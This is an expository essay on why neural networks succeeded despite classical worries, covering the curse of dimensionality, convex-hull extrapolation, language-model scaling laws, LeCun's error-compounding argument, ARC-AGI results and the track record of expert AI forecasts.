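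*Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality with Convex Neural Networks* (Bach, 2017) proves that learned features have an advantage in one case. Suppose the answer depends on the 256 inputs only through one weighted sum, whose weights are unknown. A network with one hidden layer and a suitable penalty on its weights can find that sum, so the number of inputs no longer appears in the exponent of the rate at which its error falls with more data. A kernel method built from the same units, but with their incoming weights fixed at random, does not adapt in this way. The guarantee assumes that one can find the best network, and Bach knew of no algorithm that would always do so in a reasonable time.

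The measured advantage of learned features is sometimes modest. In *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, Arora, Du and colleagues (2019) calculated the kernel corresponding to an infinitely wide convolutional network whose features stay fixed during training. This kernel classified 77% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, about six percentage points below the comparable trained network. The fully connected networks of Zhang and colleagues, which did learn their features, reached only about 52%. On this benchmark, convolution seems to have mattered more than feature learning. Poggio and colleagues argued that convolution helps mainly because each unit takes input from a small patch of the image, which suits functions built from local parts. In their analysis, reusing the same weights across the image helps less.

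The table compares the assumptions for a problem with 256 inputs, leaving out constants and logarithms:

| Assumption | Extra data needed to halve the error | Does it hold for images? |
|---|---|---|
| Two derivatives and nothing else | 37 billion billion times | Probably, but images have more structure than this |
| Two derivatives, with data on a 12-dimensional surface | 16 times | Measured, but the estimates disagree widely |
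| Barron's class, with moderate C | About 4 times | Conjectured |
| Parts with two variables and two derivatives each | 2.8 times | Conjectured |
| Two derivatives along a single relevant direction | 2.4 times | No, this is an idealized case |

Each rate is proved from its assumptions. The proofs for networks also assume that training finds good weights, except in the second row, where nearest neighbours are enough to reach the rate. So the proofs show that the curse was avoidable, and the success of networks is the main evidence that real tasks avoid it.

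### Can networks predict far from their examples?

A related objection is that learning systems can only fill in gaps between examples and fail on anything outside them. For this reason, Geman and colleagues expected general-purpose methods to give unpredictable results on perception tasks.

*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) accepted that such tasks require extrapolation but denied that this was a problem. It defined extrapolation as predicting for an input outside the convex hull of the training examples, which is the set of all their weighted averages. In two dimensions, the hull is the region inside a rubber band stretched around the points.

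In high dimensions, almost all new points fall outside the convex hull of the training examples. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Ruis, 2021), a blog post that reproduces part of the work by Balestriero and colleagues, gives a simple illustration. A square with sides of length 1 fills a ninth of a square with sides of length 3, and a cube with sides of length 1 fills a 27th of a cube with sides of length 3. In 20 dimensions, the share is less than one in three billion. Balestriero and colleagues cite a 1988 theorem about points drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions, which shows that the number of examples must exceed about 2^(d/2)/d before new points are likely to fall inside the hull. For 100 dimensions, that is about 11 trillion examples.

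Low intrinsic dimension doesn't keep new data inside the convex hull of the training data. "Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation" tested this with data on a one-dimensional curve that wound through a larger space. The number of training examples needed to keep new points inside the hull still grew exponentially with the dimension of the smallest flat space containing the curve. The paper also examined the internal features of an 18-layer network trained on ImageNet. With ten of the network's 512 features, 90% of ImageNet test images fell inside the hull of the training images, but with 30 features, only 1% did. Since such networks classify well, the paper concludes that lying outside the hull is a poor indicator of whether a prediction will be right.

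Few critics dispute that high-dimensional test points almost always fall outside the convex hull of the training data. The disagreement is about whether leaving the hull is what people mean by going beyond the data. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already pointed out that, if extrapolation is defined as leaving the hull, data of high intrinsic dimension require it even when test and training examples come from the same source. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) calls the hull test useless once there are more dimensions than examples, because practically every new point fails it.

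Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, argues that whether a test point lies inside the convex hull of the training data depends on the coordinates used. On a straight line, every point between two training points lies in their hull. If the line is bent into an arc, the points between them fall outside the hull, although their order hasn't changed. He trained small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found that he could compress the 128 outputs of their last hidden layer into four to eight numbers while preserving the networks' accuracy. In that compressed space, most test images lay inside the hull.

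He then used 16 numbers, which left about half of the test images inside the hull. Distance to the nearest training example predicted correct answers much better than whether an image was inside the hull. Images inside the hull but far from any example were more likely to be misclassified, and those just outside it were usually classified correctly if they were close to an example.

This is good evidence that the hull is the wrong test, but it doesn't revive the objection to learning from raw pixels. The compressed space exists only because the network has turned thousands of pixel values into a few numbers that separate ten classes. Learning that transformation was the difficult part, which the 1992 critics doubted a general-purpose method could do.

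*Over-parameterization* (2022) takes a middle position, finding that image classification requires extrapolation even with 64 features, but that test images lie only a limited distance outside the convex hull of the training examples. Ord (2024), in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, divides the points outside the hull into those in the flat space that the examples span and those in directions in which the examples never varied. Some corner pixels are black in every MNIST training digit, for example, so a digit with one of those pixels lit would be of the second kind. Prediction for such points depends entirely on assumptions such as simplicity. Ord's example is a curved patch of lamplight on a wall, from which a person can infer the whole cone of light in the room.

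Good test results refute the claim that networks must fail outside the convex hull of their training data, but they don't show how networks will do on new kinds of input. An ordinary test set rarely contains such inputs, because its images come from the same source as the training images.

### Can dimension predict how fast networks improve?

If low dimension is what makes learning possible, it might also determine how quickly error falls as networks grow. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, tried to derive that rate. They assumed unlimited data, so that only the size of the network matters. Suppose the data lie on a surface of d dimensions, and a network with N parameters divides the surface into about N cells and fits a flat piece to each. The cells have sides of length N^(−1/d). A flat piece misses a smooth function by an amount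 proportional to the square of that length, and squaring the error gives

error ∝ N^(−4/d)

This is still the curse of dimensionality, but it depends on the dimension of the data rather than the number of inputs. The data are unlimited, so noise does not affect the rate, and the exponent is 4/d instead of Stone's 4/(4 + d).

They first tested the formula on artificial tasks, in which "student" networks learned to copy a random "teacher" network with between 2 and 19 inputs. They measured the exponent that describes how fast the students' error fell with network size, and estimated the dimension from distances between the outputs of the students' last hidden layers. Four divided by the exponent was close to the estimated dimension.

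In another test, the teacher's output was the sum of two separate functions, one with three inputs and one with six. The estimated dimension was roughly the total for both functions, but the exponent matched the six-input function alone. This supports the idea that networks can exploit functions built from simpler parts, at least when those parts are added together.

The formula also fitted small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 quite well. On MNIST and house numbers, the error curves were too irregular for a good test. For GPT-2, a language model, the known exponent of about 0.076 implies 53 dimensions, but Sharma and Kaplan measured more than 90. They had allowed for this by treating 4/d as a minimum for the exponent, since error should fall faster when the function is simpler than the worst case. The minimum is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because any measured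 dimension above the implied one agrees with it. They called their dimension estimates fairly accurate up to about 20 and less reliable above that.

*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) extends the account to the number of training examples. It also reports that merging classes into broader ones leaves the exponent for data unchanged, which suggests that the exponent depends more on the inputs than on the particular labels.

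The most serious recent problem concerns the measurements. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) examines the nearest-neighbour methods that both Pope and colleagues and Sharma and Kaplan used. Most network layers can stretch distances only by a limited factor, so they can't increase the true dimension of the data. Yet the estimates typically rise through the early layers before they fall, both in image networks and in language models such as Llama-3.1-8B. Besides being too low, then, the estimates can move in the wrong direction, which makes even comparisons between layers unreliable.

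The teacher-student results are therefore stronger evidence than the rest, because the researchers set the number of inputs themselves and the exponent varied with it as expected. For real images and text, the exponent may match only whatever these methods measure, rather than the data's true dimension.

Even if the formula had fit perfectly, it would have been little use to a forecaster in 1992. Sharma and Kaplan estimated the dimension from the internal outputs of trained networks, so the forecaster would have had to train a network successfully before using the formula to predict how much a larger one would improve.

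## Did the same reasoning mislead people about language models?

Most large language models have had more training examples than parameters, although people often cite them as the most extreme case of networks that should have overfitted and didn't. A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), so every token of its training text serves as an example. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) lists the figures for the first four models below. The figures for the last two come from their developers' technical reports.

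| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher (2021) | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG (2022) | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 1 trillion | 15.5 trillion | about 15 |
| Qwen3-32B (2025) | 33 billion | 36 trillion | about 1,100 |

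Kimi K2 uses only about 32 billion of its parameters for any one token, so it had nearly 500 training tokens for each parameter in use. Megatron-Turing NLG is the exception, with about two parameters per token. By Baum and Haussler's 1989 rule of ten examples per weight, GPT-3 was also too large for its data, but Chinchilla was not. (The comparison is loose, since the rule was meant for classifiers with a 10% error rate.)

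Double descent therefore doesn't explain why language models work. It concerns models that fit their training data exactly. Language models don't come close to doing so, because many different words can follow most passages and developers usually train a model on each passage only once or a few times. Hoffmann and colleagues could even use training error to estimate test error, since a model trained on each passage once predicts every token before learning from it.

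### Error that fell predictably

Language models' error fell with surprising regularity as the models grew. Researchers measure this error by the loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14%.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. For a model with N parameters and plenty of text, they found

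loss = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076

For a large model with only D tokens of text, they found

loss = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095

With a computing budget C spent as efficiently as possible, the loss was proportional to C^−0.050. Ten times as many parameters cut the loss by 16%, ten times as much text by 20%, and ten times as much computation by 11%. A 40-fold change in the network's ratio of width to depth had only a slight effect.

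Statisticians already knew power laws of this kind, since Stone's 1982 rates have the same form, and Hestness and colleagues had reported similar curves for neural networks in 2017. But nobody could derive the exponents for text in advance. (Sharma and Kaplan's attempt to explain the 0.076 by the dimension of the data came afterwards.)

Overfitting appeared in the 2020 results, but it was milder than the textbooks described. Kaplan and colleagues found that the penalty for having too little text depends on N^0.74/D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training text. A model eight times as large therefore needs only about five times as much text to keep the penalty constant. In classical linear regression, it would need eight times as many examples.

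Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with up to 16 billion parameters, and fitted a different formula:

loss = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

The constant 1.69 estimates the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The term with N is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the term with D is the loss added by limited training text. For Gopher, these terms are 0.052 and 0.251, giving a total loss of 1.99. For Chinchilla, they are 0.083 and 0.163, giving 1.94. Hoffmann and colleagues had designed Chinchilla to test this prediction, using as much compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and over four times the text. Chinchilla clearly outperformed Gopher, and on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, it scored 67.5%, more than seven points higher.

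The 2022 formula comes from a classical way of splitting up error, and it looks like the bias-variance trade-off. In linear regression, the error from limited data is proportional to the number of parameters, so a model can be too large. But the data term in the 2022 formula doesn't contain N, the number of parameters, so for a fixed amount of text, a larger model always has a lower predicted loss. The formula works well for models trained mostly on fresh text, but there was no reason to trust it for models trained many times on a small amount of text.

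In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended that developers with ten times the computation train a model 5.5 times as large on 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues later recommended increasing both by a factor of about 3.2. Most developers had followed the 2020 advice and trained ever larger models on about 300 billion tokens. The textbooks warned that too many parameters would make a model predict badly. Gopher's size did not have that effect, but its developers could have used the same computation better by training a smaller model on more text.

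Hoffmann and colleagues traced the disagreement partly to the step size, which developers normally shrink over the course of training. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for all their models and measured some losses partway through, while the steps were still large, which made short training look less effective than it was. Most of the models in Kaplan's study were also very small. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a version of the step-size explanation. But Tomer Porian and colleagues reproduced Kaplan's 2020 result in 2024 and found that shrinking the step size was not essential. They attributed the gap to how the computation in the last layer was counted, a warm-up phase that was too long, and training settings that did not suit every model size.

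The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter has held up reasonably well for its original purpose. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the 2022 parameter counts could be read in ways that differ by up to 15%, but that the choice made little difference to the recommended ratio. Developers now exceed it mainly because it ignores the computation needed to run a model after training. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) compares two models with the same loss, one with 7 billion parameters and 276 billion training tokens, the other with 5.4 billion parameters and 367 billion tokens. The smaller model takes more computation to train, but 2.6% less in total once each has processed 200 billion tokens for users, and the saving grows with further use. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha et al., 2025) puts the ratio at up to 2,000 for models meant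 to run with little computation.

These formulas are empirical fits, not proven theorems. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats them as local fits because the slope can differ from one range to another. They predict loss, and even knowing a future model's loss isn't enough to predict which tasks it will be able to do.

### Overfitting when text runs out

Training at high ratios of text to parameters requires fresh text. Kim and colleagues estimate that the text on the web grows by 3% a year, while the computation used for training quadruples each year. After five years at those rates, there would be 16% more text and about 1,000 times as much computation. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) predicts that data will be the true limit in the long run, with shortages already acute in medicine, mathematics and high-quality code.

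Developers can respond by training on the same text several times. Muennighoff and colleagues measured what that is worth in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023). They modelled the value of repeated text as decaying exponentially. If a model reads its text K times, the benefit equals that of

1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−(K − 1)/15.4))

passes through fresh text of the same length. Four passes are worth about 3.7 fresh ones, 16 are worth 10.6, and 40 are worth 15.2. No number of passes is worth more than 16.4. Up to four passes are therefore nearly as good as new text, and beyond about 40 there is almost nothing left to gain. They also found that adding computer code to the text could double the usable data.

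In this formula, extra passes can become useless but never harmful, yet Kim and colleagues found that they can do harm. They trained models on only 200 million tokens of web text, with no limit on computation. The loss of a model with 300 million parameters fell and then rose as they repeated the text. Even when they tuned the number of passes for each model size, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. Muennighoff and colleagues had seen overfitting too, but left most of those runs out when they fitted their formula.

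This is the situation the textbooks had in mind, with seven parameters per token and a model that reads the same examples over and over. Kim and colleagues fixed it with an old statistical remedy, a stronger penalty on large weights. Language model developers usually apply weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, at a strength of 0.1. For the largest models here, the best value was 3.2. With the penalty, step size and number of passes all tuned together, larger models were better again:

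loss = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

where N is in billions of parameters. The formula gives 3.60 for 300 million parameters and 3.47 for 1.4 billion. Kim and colleagues point out that this agrees with the theory of linear regression, where a well-chosen penalty removes the peak of double descent.

They then got more out of the same text by averaging the predictions of several models. Together, three models of 300 million parameters each, trained from different random starts, reached a lower loss than the 3.43 that their formula gives for a single model of unlimited size. They estimate that averaging an unlimited number of these models would bring the loss down to 3.27 if each trained for longer and with a weaker penalty than would be best for a model used alone. Each model then overfits more, but averaging cancels much of the damage. Averaging larger models should match the standard method with 5.17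 times as much text. A single small model trained to imitate eight others kept 83% of the benefit of averaging them.

So the textbooks were right that such models overfit and right about the remedy, but wrong to recommend a smaller model. It is uncertain how far the numbers apply to commercial models, because Kimi K2 was trained on more than 75,000 times as much text as these experiments used, and Kim and colleagues had to extrapolate to argue that the gains persist. In a more practical test, they continued training an existing model on mathematical text. Repeating about 4 billion tokens and averaging several models worked better than the usual single pass through all 73 billion.

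Research on repetition is now a small field. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) builds on earlier work, including a theoretical study of linear regression which found that larger datasets can be repeated more often. If that holds for language models, experiments with 200 million tokens make repetition look worse than it would be at full scale.

### Do small errors compound?

Yann LeCun, who defended neural networks against Vapnik in the 1990s, later became the best-known critic of autoregressive language models, which write one token at a time and base each on those before it. In posts from 2023, which the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces, he wrote e for the probability that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

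(1 − e)^n

| Error rate per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

LeCun accepted that training could reduce e, but not that it could remove the problem. In his slides for a September 2025 seminar at New York University, he called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)", as quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

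The arithmetic is correct, but Miranda (2026) points out in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that the conclusion depends on three assumptions: the error rate is the same at every token, errors are independent, and the model can never recover from an error.

The formula's result depends heavily on the assumption that errors are independent. Suppose a model gets 10% of the tokens wrong in one answer out of ten and makes no errors in the others. Its average error rate is 1%, as in the top row of the table, but 90% of its 1,000-token answers are flawless, where the formula gives 0.004%. LeCun acknowledges this, calling independence "a very strong assumption" in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, from March 2024.

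The assumption that errors are permanent matters even more. If a model goes wrong at 1% of tokens but has a 10% chance of recovering at each later token, it will be on a correct line of reasoning about 91% of the time, however long the text. An outside checker helps too. If a proof has 100 steps and each attempt at a step succeeds 90% of the time, the whole proof succeeds about once in 38,000 tries without checking. If a proof checker such as Lean rejects every bad step and the model gets three independent attempts at each, the whole proof succeeds about 90% of the time. This figure is optimistic because models tend to repeat their mistakes, so real attempts are not fully independent.

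Miranda proposed measuring which description fits real systems better and did not report a result. But performance on long tasks is already strong evidence against the simple formula. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, such as the cycle double cover conjecture. One uncorrected error can ruin a long proof, so either the error rate per token was extremely low or the model corrected its errors along the way.

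LeCun also connected his argument to the curse of dimensionality. He told Fridman that developers can train a model on the questions most people ask, but that those are a tiny fraction of all possible questions, and the model will produce nonsense outside them. Geman and colleagues had reasoned similarly about images in 1992, but networks turned out not to need training data that covered the possible inputs. LeCun had co-written the 2021 paper arguing that networks predict well outside the convex hull of their training data. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* made a similar point about text, writing that a long answer may well be unlike anything in the training data, but it doesn't follow that it will be incoherent or false.

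LeCun's best defence is that he was describing a system that answers straight away, without planning or checking. He told Fridman that such a model spends a fixed amount of computation per token, however hard the question, and he expected systems that plan their answers to appear within a few years. They did, but he was wrong to think their design would be "extremely different" from that of autoregressive models. Today's reasoning models still write one token at a time. They can spend more computation on harder questions because they write a long train of thought before answering.

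He would prefer a model that scores complete answers and then searches for the one with the best score. *Why Energy-Based Models?* (2026) explains that errors can't build up in the same way, because no token is final until the whole answer is, but that turning the scores into probabilities requires a sum over all possible answers. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^4505 answers of 1,000 tokens, whereas an autoregressive model only has to compare 32,000 options a thousand times.

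LeCun has not withdrawn his conclusion. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that he told an audience in April 2026 that language models were not the future of AI. In a debate with Adam Brown of Google DeepMind, which The Decoder covered, he stressed that they lack a basic understanding of physical reality. The models' success in mathematics doesn't address that objection, which doesn't depend on the formula.

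### Do models only recombine what they have seen?

Other critics argued that language models can only rearrange their training data. In 2021, Emily Bender and colleagues called such a model a "stochastic parrot" that stitches together word sequences without reference to meaning. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, made the more testable claim that a model can become skilled at almost any task with enough training data. He concluded that high scores are weak evidence of intelligence, which he equated with learning new things efficiently. According to The Decoder, he thinks the focus on ever larger models blurred the difference between memorized skill and the ability to handle unfamiliar problems.

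In 2019, Chollet published a test of that ability, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), from the organization that now runs the tests, reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the private puzzles.

For five years, the results supported Chollet. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, although the models had become far better at other tasks. Then in December 2024, OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained it on the public practice puzzles, but the test puzzles were different. Chollet revised his view at once, calling the result a surprising step change and writing that "all intuition about AI capabilities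 will need to get updated" (quoted in Willison, 2024).

The next version, ARC-AGI-2, restored the gap for a while. The organizers kept only puzzles that at least two untrained people had solved, and o3 scored about 3%. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cited this score, along with slow progress on similar problems, as strong evidence against human-level AI in the very near future. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 95.8%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

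ARC-AGI-3 was meant to be harder to prepare for. It consists of small games without instructions, and the player has to work out the rules and the goal by experiment. When the test launched in March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reported that people could solve every game and that frontier models scored under 1%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. Chollet expected models to need about a year to master the test, but GPT-6 Astra practically mastered it in September.

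A model's score depends on what information it retains between moves. The standard setup keeps only the notes the model writes. The adapted setup also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and summarizes long histories instead of cutting them off.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra's best scores in September were 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on the adapted one. For November, ARC Prize lists 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2. These are presumably adapted scores, since the same list shows 99.95% for GPT-6.

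The adapted setup grew out of a dispute over GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored only 7.8% in July because the official setup discarded its reasoning after every move, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI objected that this measured the setup as much as the model. ARC Prize replied that fair comparisons required common conditions, and it now reports both the standard and adapted scores. The adapted score seems the better guide to whether a model can work out an unfamiliar game, since people also remember their reasoning from one move to the next. But even the standard score of 62.7% is far too high for a system that can only repeat memorized solutions.

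The standard scores are also hard to reconcile with the idea that every extra token is one more chance of a fatal error. GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at the low setting for reasoning effort, 38.6% at medium and 62.7% at maximum. (With reasoning switched off, it scored 35.2%, so the pattern is not perfect.)

ARC Prize also wrongly predicted that models would need many more moves than people, even on games the models could solve. In one adapted run, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the typical successful human player on 96% of the levels, and about half as many on average. The human figures come from roughly 500 members of the public. ARC Prize acknowledged the mistake but added, "we are not claiming that it is AGI", because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of the real world.

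Chollet was arguably right about the models he was criticizing. Making models larger barely raised their scores on his tests until developers also trained them to reason at length. The tests also detected real gaps. In November 2026, Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, so a model can become good at one kind of new puzzle without being able to explore a new game. However, the expectation that these gaps would last was wrong.

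Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had long argued that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, saw the September result as a vindication. GPT-6 Astra had developed a compact shorthand for the objects and rules of each game and used it to plan its moves. But Marcus (2026) adds in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that nobody knows how robust this ability is, and he expects many problems on open-ended tasks whose results are hard to check. He was partly right about symbols, because the model did rely on explicit rules, but it worked out those rules while playing instead of having them built in by its designers. Geman and colleagues had likewise expected that designers would have to supply the important structure.

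The word "recombine" is also ambiguous. It could mean that a model can only handle problems close to its training examples, which the ARC results refute. It could also mean that a model builds new solutions out of familiar parts, which may be true but is hardly a limitation. Choosing any of twenty basic operations at each of ten steps gives about ten trillion procedures, and nearly all of them would be new to any model.

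## How accurate have expert forecasts of AI progress been?

LeCun and Chollet both made wrong predictions about language models, but a few famous failures don't show how often experts are wrong. Since 2016, researchers have run several fairer tests, in which they ask many people the same precise question in advance and score all the answers. Progress on tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge has usually been faster than the typical forecast. Experts have often, but not always, been more accurate than generalists, and some forecasts, particularly about robots, were too optimistic.

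### The 2021 forecasts for MATH and MMLU

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts for four benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare models. The forecasters worked through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. They estimated the best score that any system would have reached by 30 June in each of the next four years, and each question carried $5,000 in prizes. Steinhardt published the first results in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022):

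| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (school competition problems) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Something Something v2 (video recognition) | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (pictures altered to fool a classifier) | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

The MATH and MMLU results were both far into the tails of the forecasters' probability distributions. Steinhardt had thought the forecasters were too bold in expecting a score above 50% on MATH by 2025, because the best score at the time was 6.9%. When his group released the test, at least one person told them it was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. He suspected that most machine learning researchers would have done even worse than the Hypermind forecasters, but those researchers had not registered any predictions.

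Part of the error came from the platform, which limited how much uncertainty forecasters could express on some questions. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, about $2,500 for forecasts without this limit. The group had estimated only about a one in four chance of a score above 50.3% by 2026.

The forecast's accuracy also depended heavily on the exact deadline. The 50.3% came from Minerva, a Google model announced on the day the question closed. Before Minerva, the best score was about 7%, so a deadline one day earlier would have made the same forecast slightly too high. When progress comes in jumps like this, a forecaster with a roughly correct view of what is possible can still get the date badly wrong.

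Steinhardt then registered his own forecasts for June 2023, with written reasons. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports a best MATH score of 69.6%. He had given a 41% chance to a lower score, so the result was close to the middle of his range. On MMLU, he had given a 66% chance to a score below the actual one. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better than him. The MMLU result again fell far outside the Hypermind forecasters' range, although Steinhardt had publicly called their median of 72.5% too low and explained that combining two existing methods should already give 74.2%.

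This changed his opinion of experts. The poor predictions he remembered from 2021 came from hallway conversations, and experts who wrote down probabilities did much better. He also thought that experts who register forecasts may be better forecasters than those who don't.

### Surveys of AI researchers

The longest record comes from AI Impacts, a research group that surveyed authors at leading machine learning conferences. It got answers from 352 researchers in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. For the main question, respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) combines the answers from each survey into a single forecast. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of reaching this point by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in the 2022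 survey and by 2047 in the 2023 survey. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released between the last two surveys, when the estimate moved 13 years earlier.

Small changes in wording move these dates by more than that. Other respondents estimated when machines could take over every *occupation*, and their combined date in 2023 was 2116, almost 70 years later than the date for every task, although occupations are made up of tasks. Researchers who named the year with a 50% chance put machines that can do every task 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put them 34 years away. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the same drift towards earlier dates across surveys, and warns of framing effects, selection bias and anchoring in all of them. The respondents also mostly differed from round to round. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes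 a 2019 survey that went back to respondents from 2016, apparently the first to do so.

Nobody can check a forecast for 2047 yet, but Levermore (2023) checked the 2016 survey's forecasts for 32 narrower tasks after six and a half years. By his reading, the researchers had expected about nine of the tasks to be feasible by then, and ten were.

He also calculated a Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability given and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. The researchers got 0.21. They would have scored about 0.27 if they had made every waiting time 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had shortened every one by the same factor, so they judged the overall pace well.

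The researchers were much worse at judging which tasks would come first. Someone who gave every task a 28% chance (nine out of 32) would have scored about 0.22, nearly the same as they did. This comparison is slightly unfair to the researchers, because Levermore rounded their probabilities down. They did have some idea of the order, since the score worsened to 0.31 when he shuffled their dates among the tasks.

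Text generation and coding progressed faster than AI researchers expected, while games and robotics progressed more slowly. The median researcher gave even odds that AI would write good Python code within ten years, and Levermore judged that it was already doing so in early 2023. Researchers expected folding laundry as well as a person to take five and a half years and Angry Birds to take four, but AI had achieved neither by then.

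Forecasts about mathematics had the largest errors. In 2016, the median forecast was that AI would take 35 years to win the Putnam, a mathematics contest for North American university students. In 2023, Grace and colleagues' respondents expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems worth publishing in top journals, and 27 years to solve long-standing open problems such as the Millennium Prize problems. An AI-assisted proof settled one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026, about 24 years before the date by which they thought success was as likely as not.

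### Experts and superforecasters on the same questions

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 allows a direct comparison between specialists and generalists. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 people. Some were experts on particular subjects, including AI, and the others were superforecasters, generalists with an outstanding record of predicting events, mostly in world politics. They answered 172 questions, of which 38 now have known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probability that each group had given to what actually happened:

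| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts gave the actual outcomes about two and a half times the probability that the superforecasters did, but both groups thought each outcome unlikely.

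Part of the experts' advantage may have come from recent news rather than insight. The tournament's first round closed at about the time Minerva appeared, with a score of 50.3% on MATH. Steinhardt thinks the experts may have heard about this result in time. The superforecasters gave only a 5% chance in that round that the best MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55%. They raised their estimates in the second round, but these were still lower than the experts' estimates.

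Across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects like climate technology and nuclear weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public. But the typical individual in either group did worse than two mechanical rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but still did not beat extending the trend.

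A trend line would not necessarily have predicted the AI results. The institute explains that the mechanical rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. For MATH there was hardly any trend to extend in 2021, since the test was new and every score was below 7%. A commenter on Steinhardt's first post made the better suggestion of looking at how scores on other new tests had changed. On LAMBADA, in which a model has to supply the last word of a passage, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the paper that introduced it. A forecaster who knew that history would at least have allowed for a jump on MATH.

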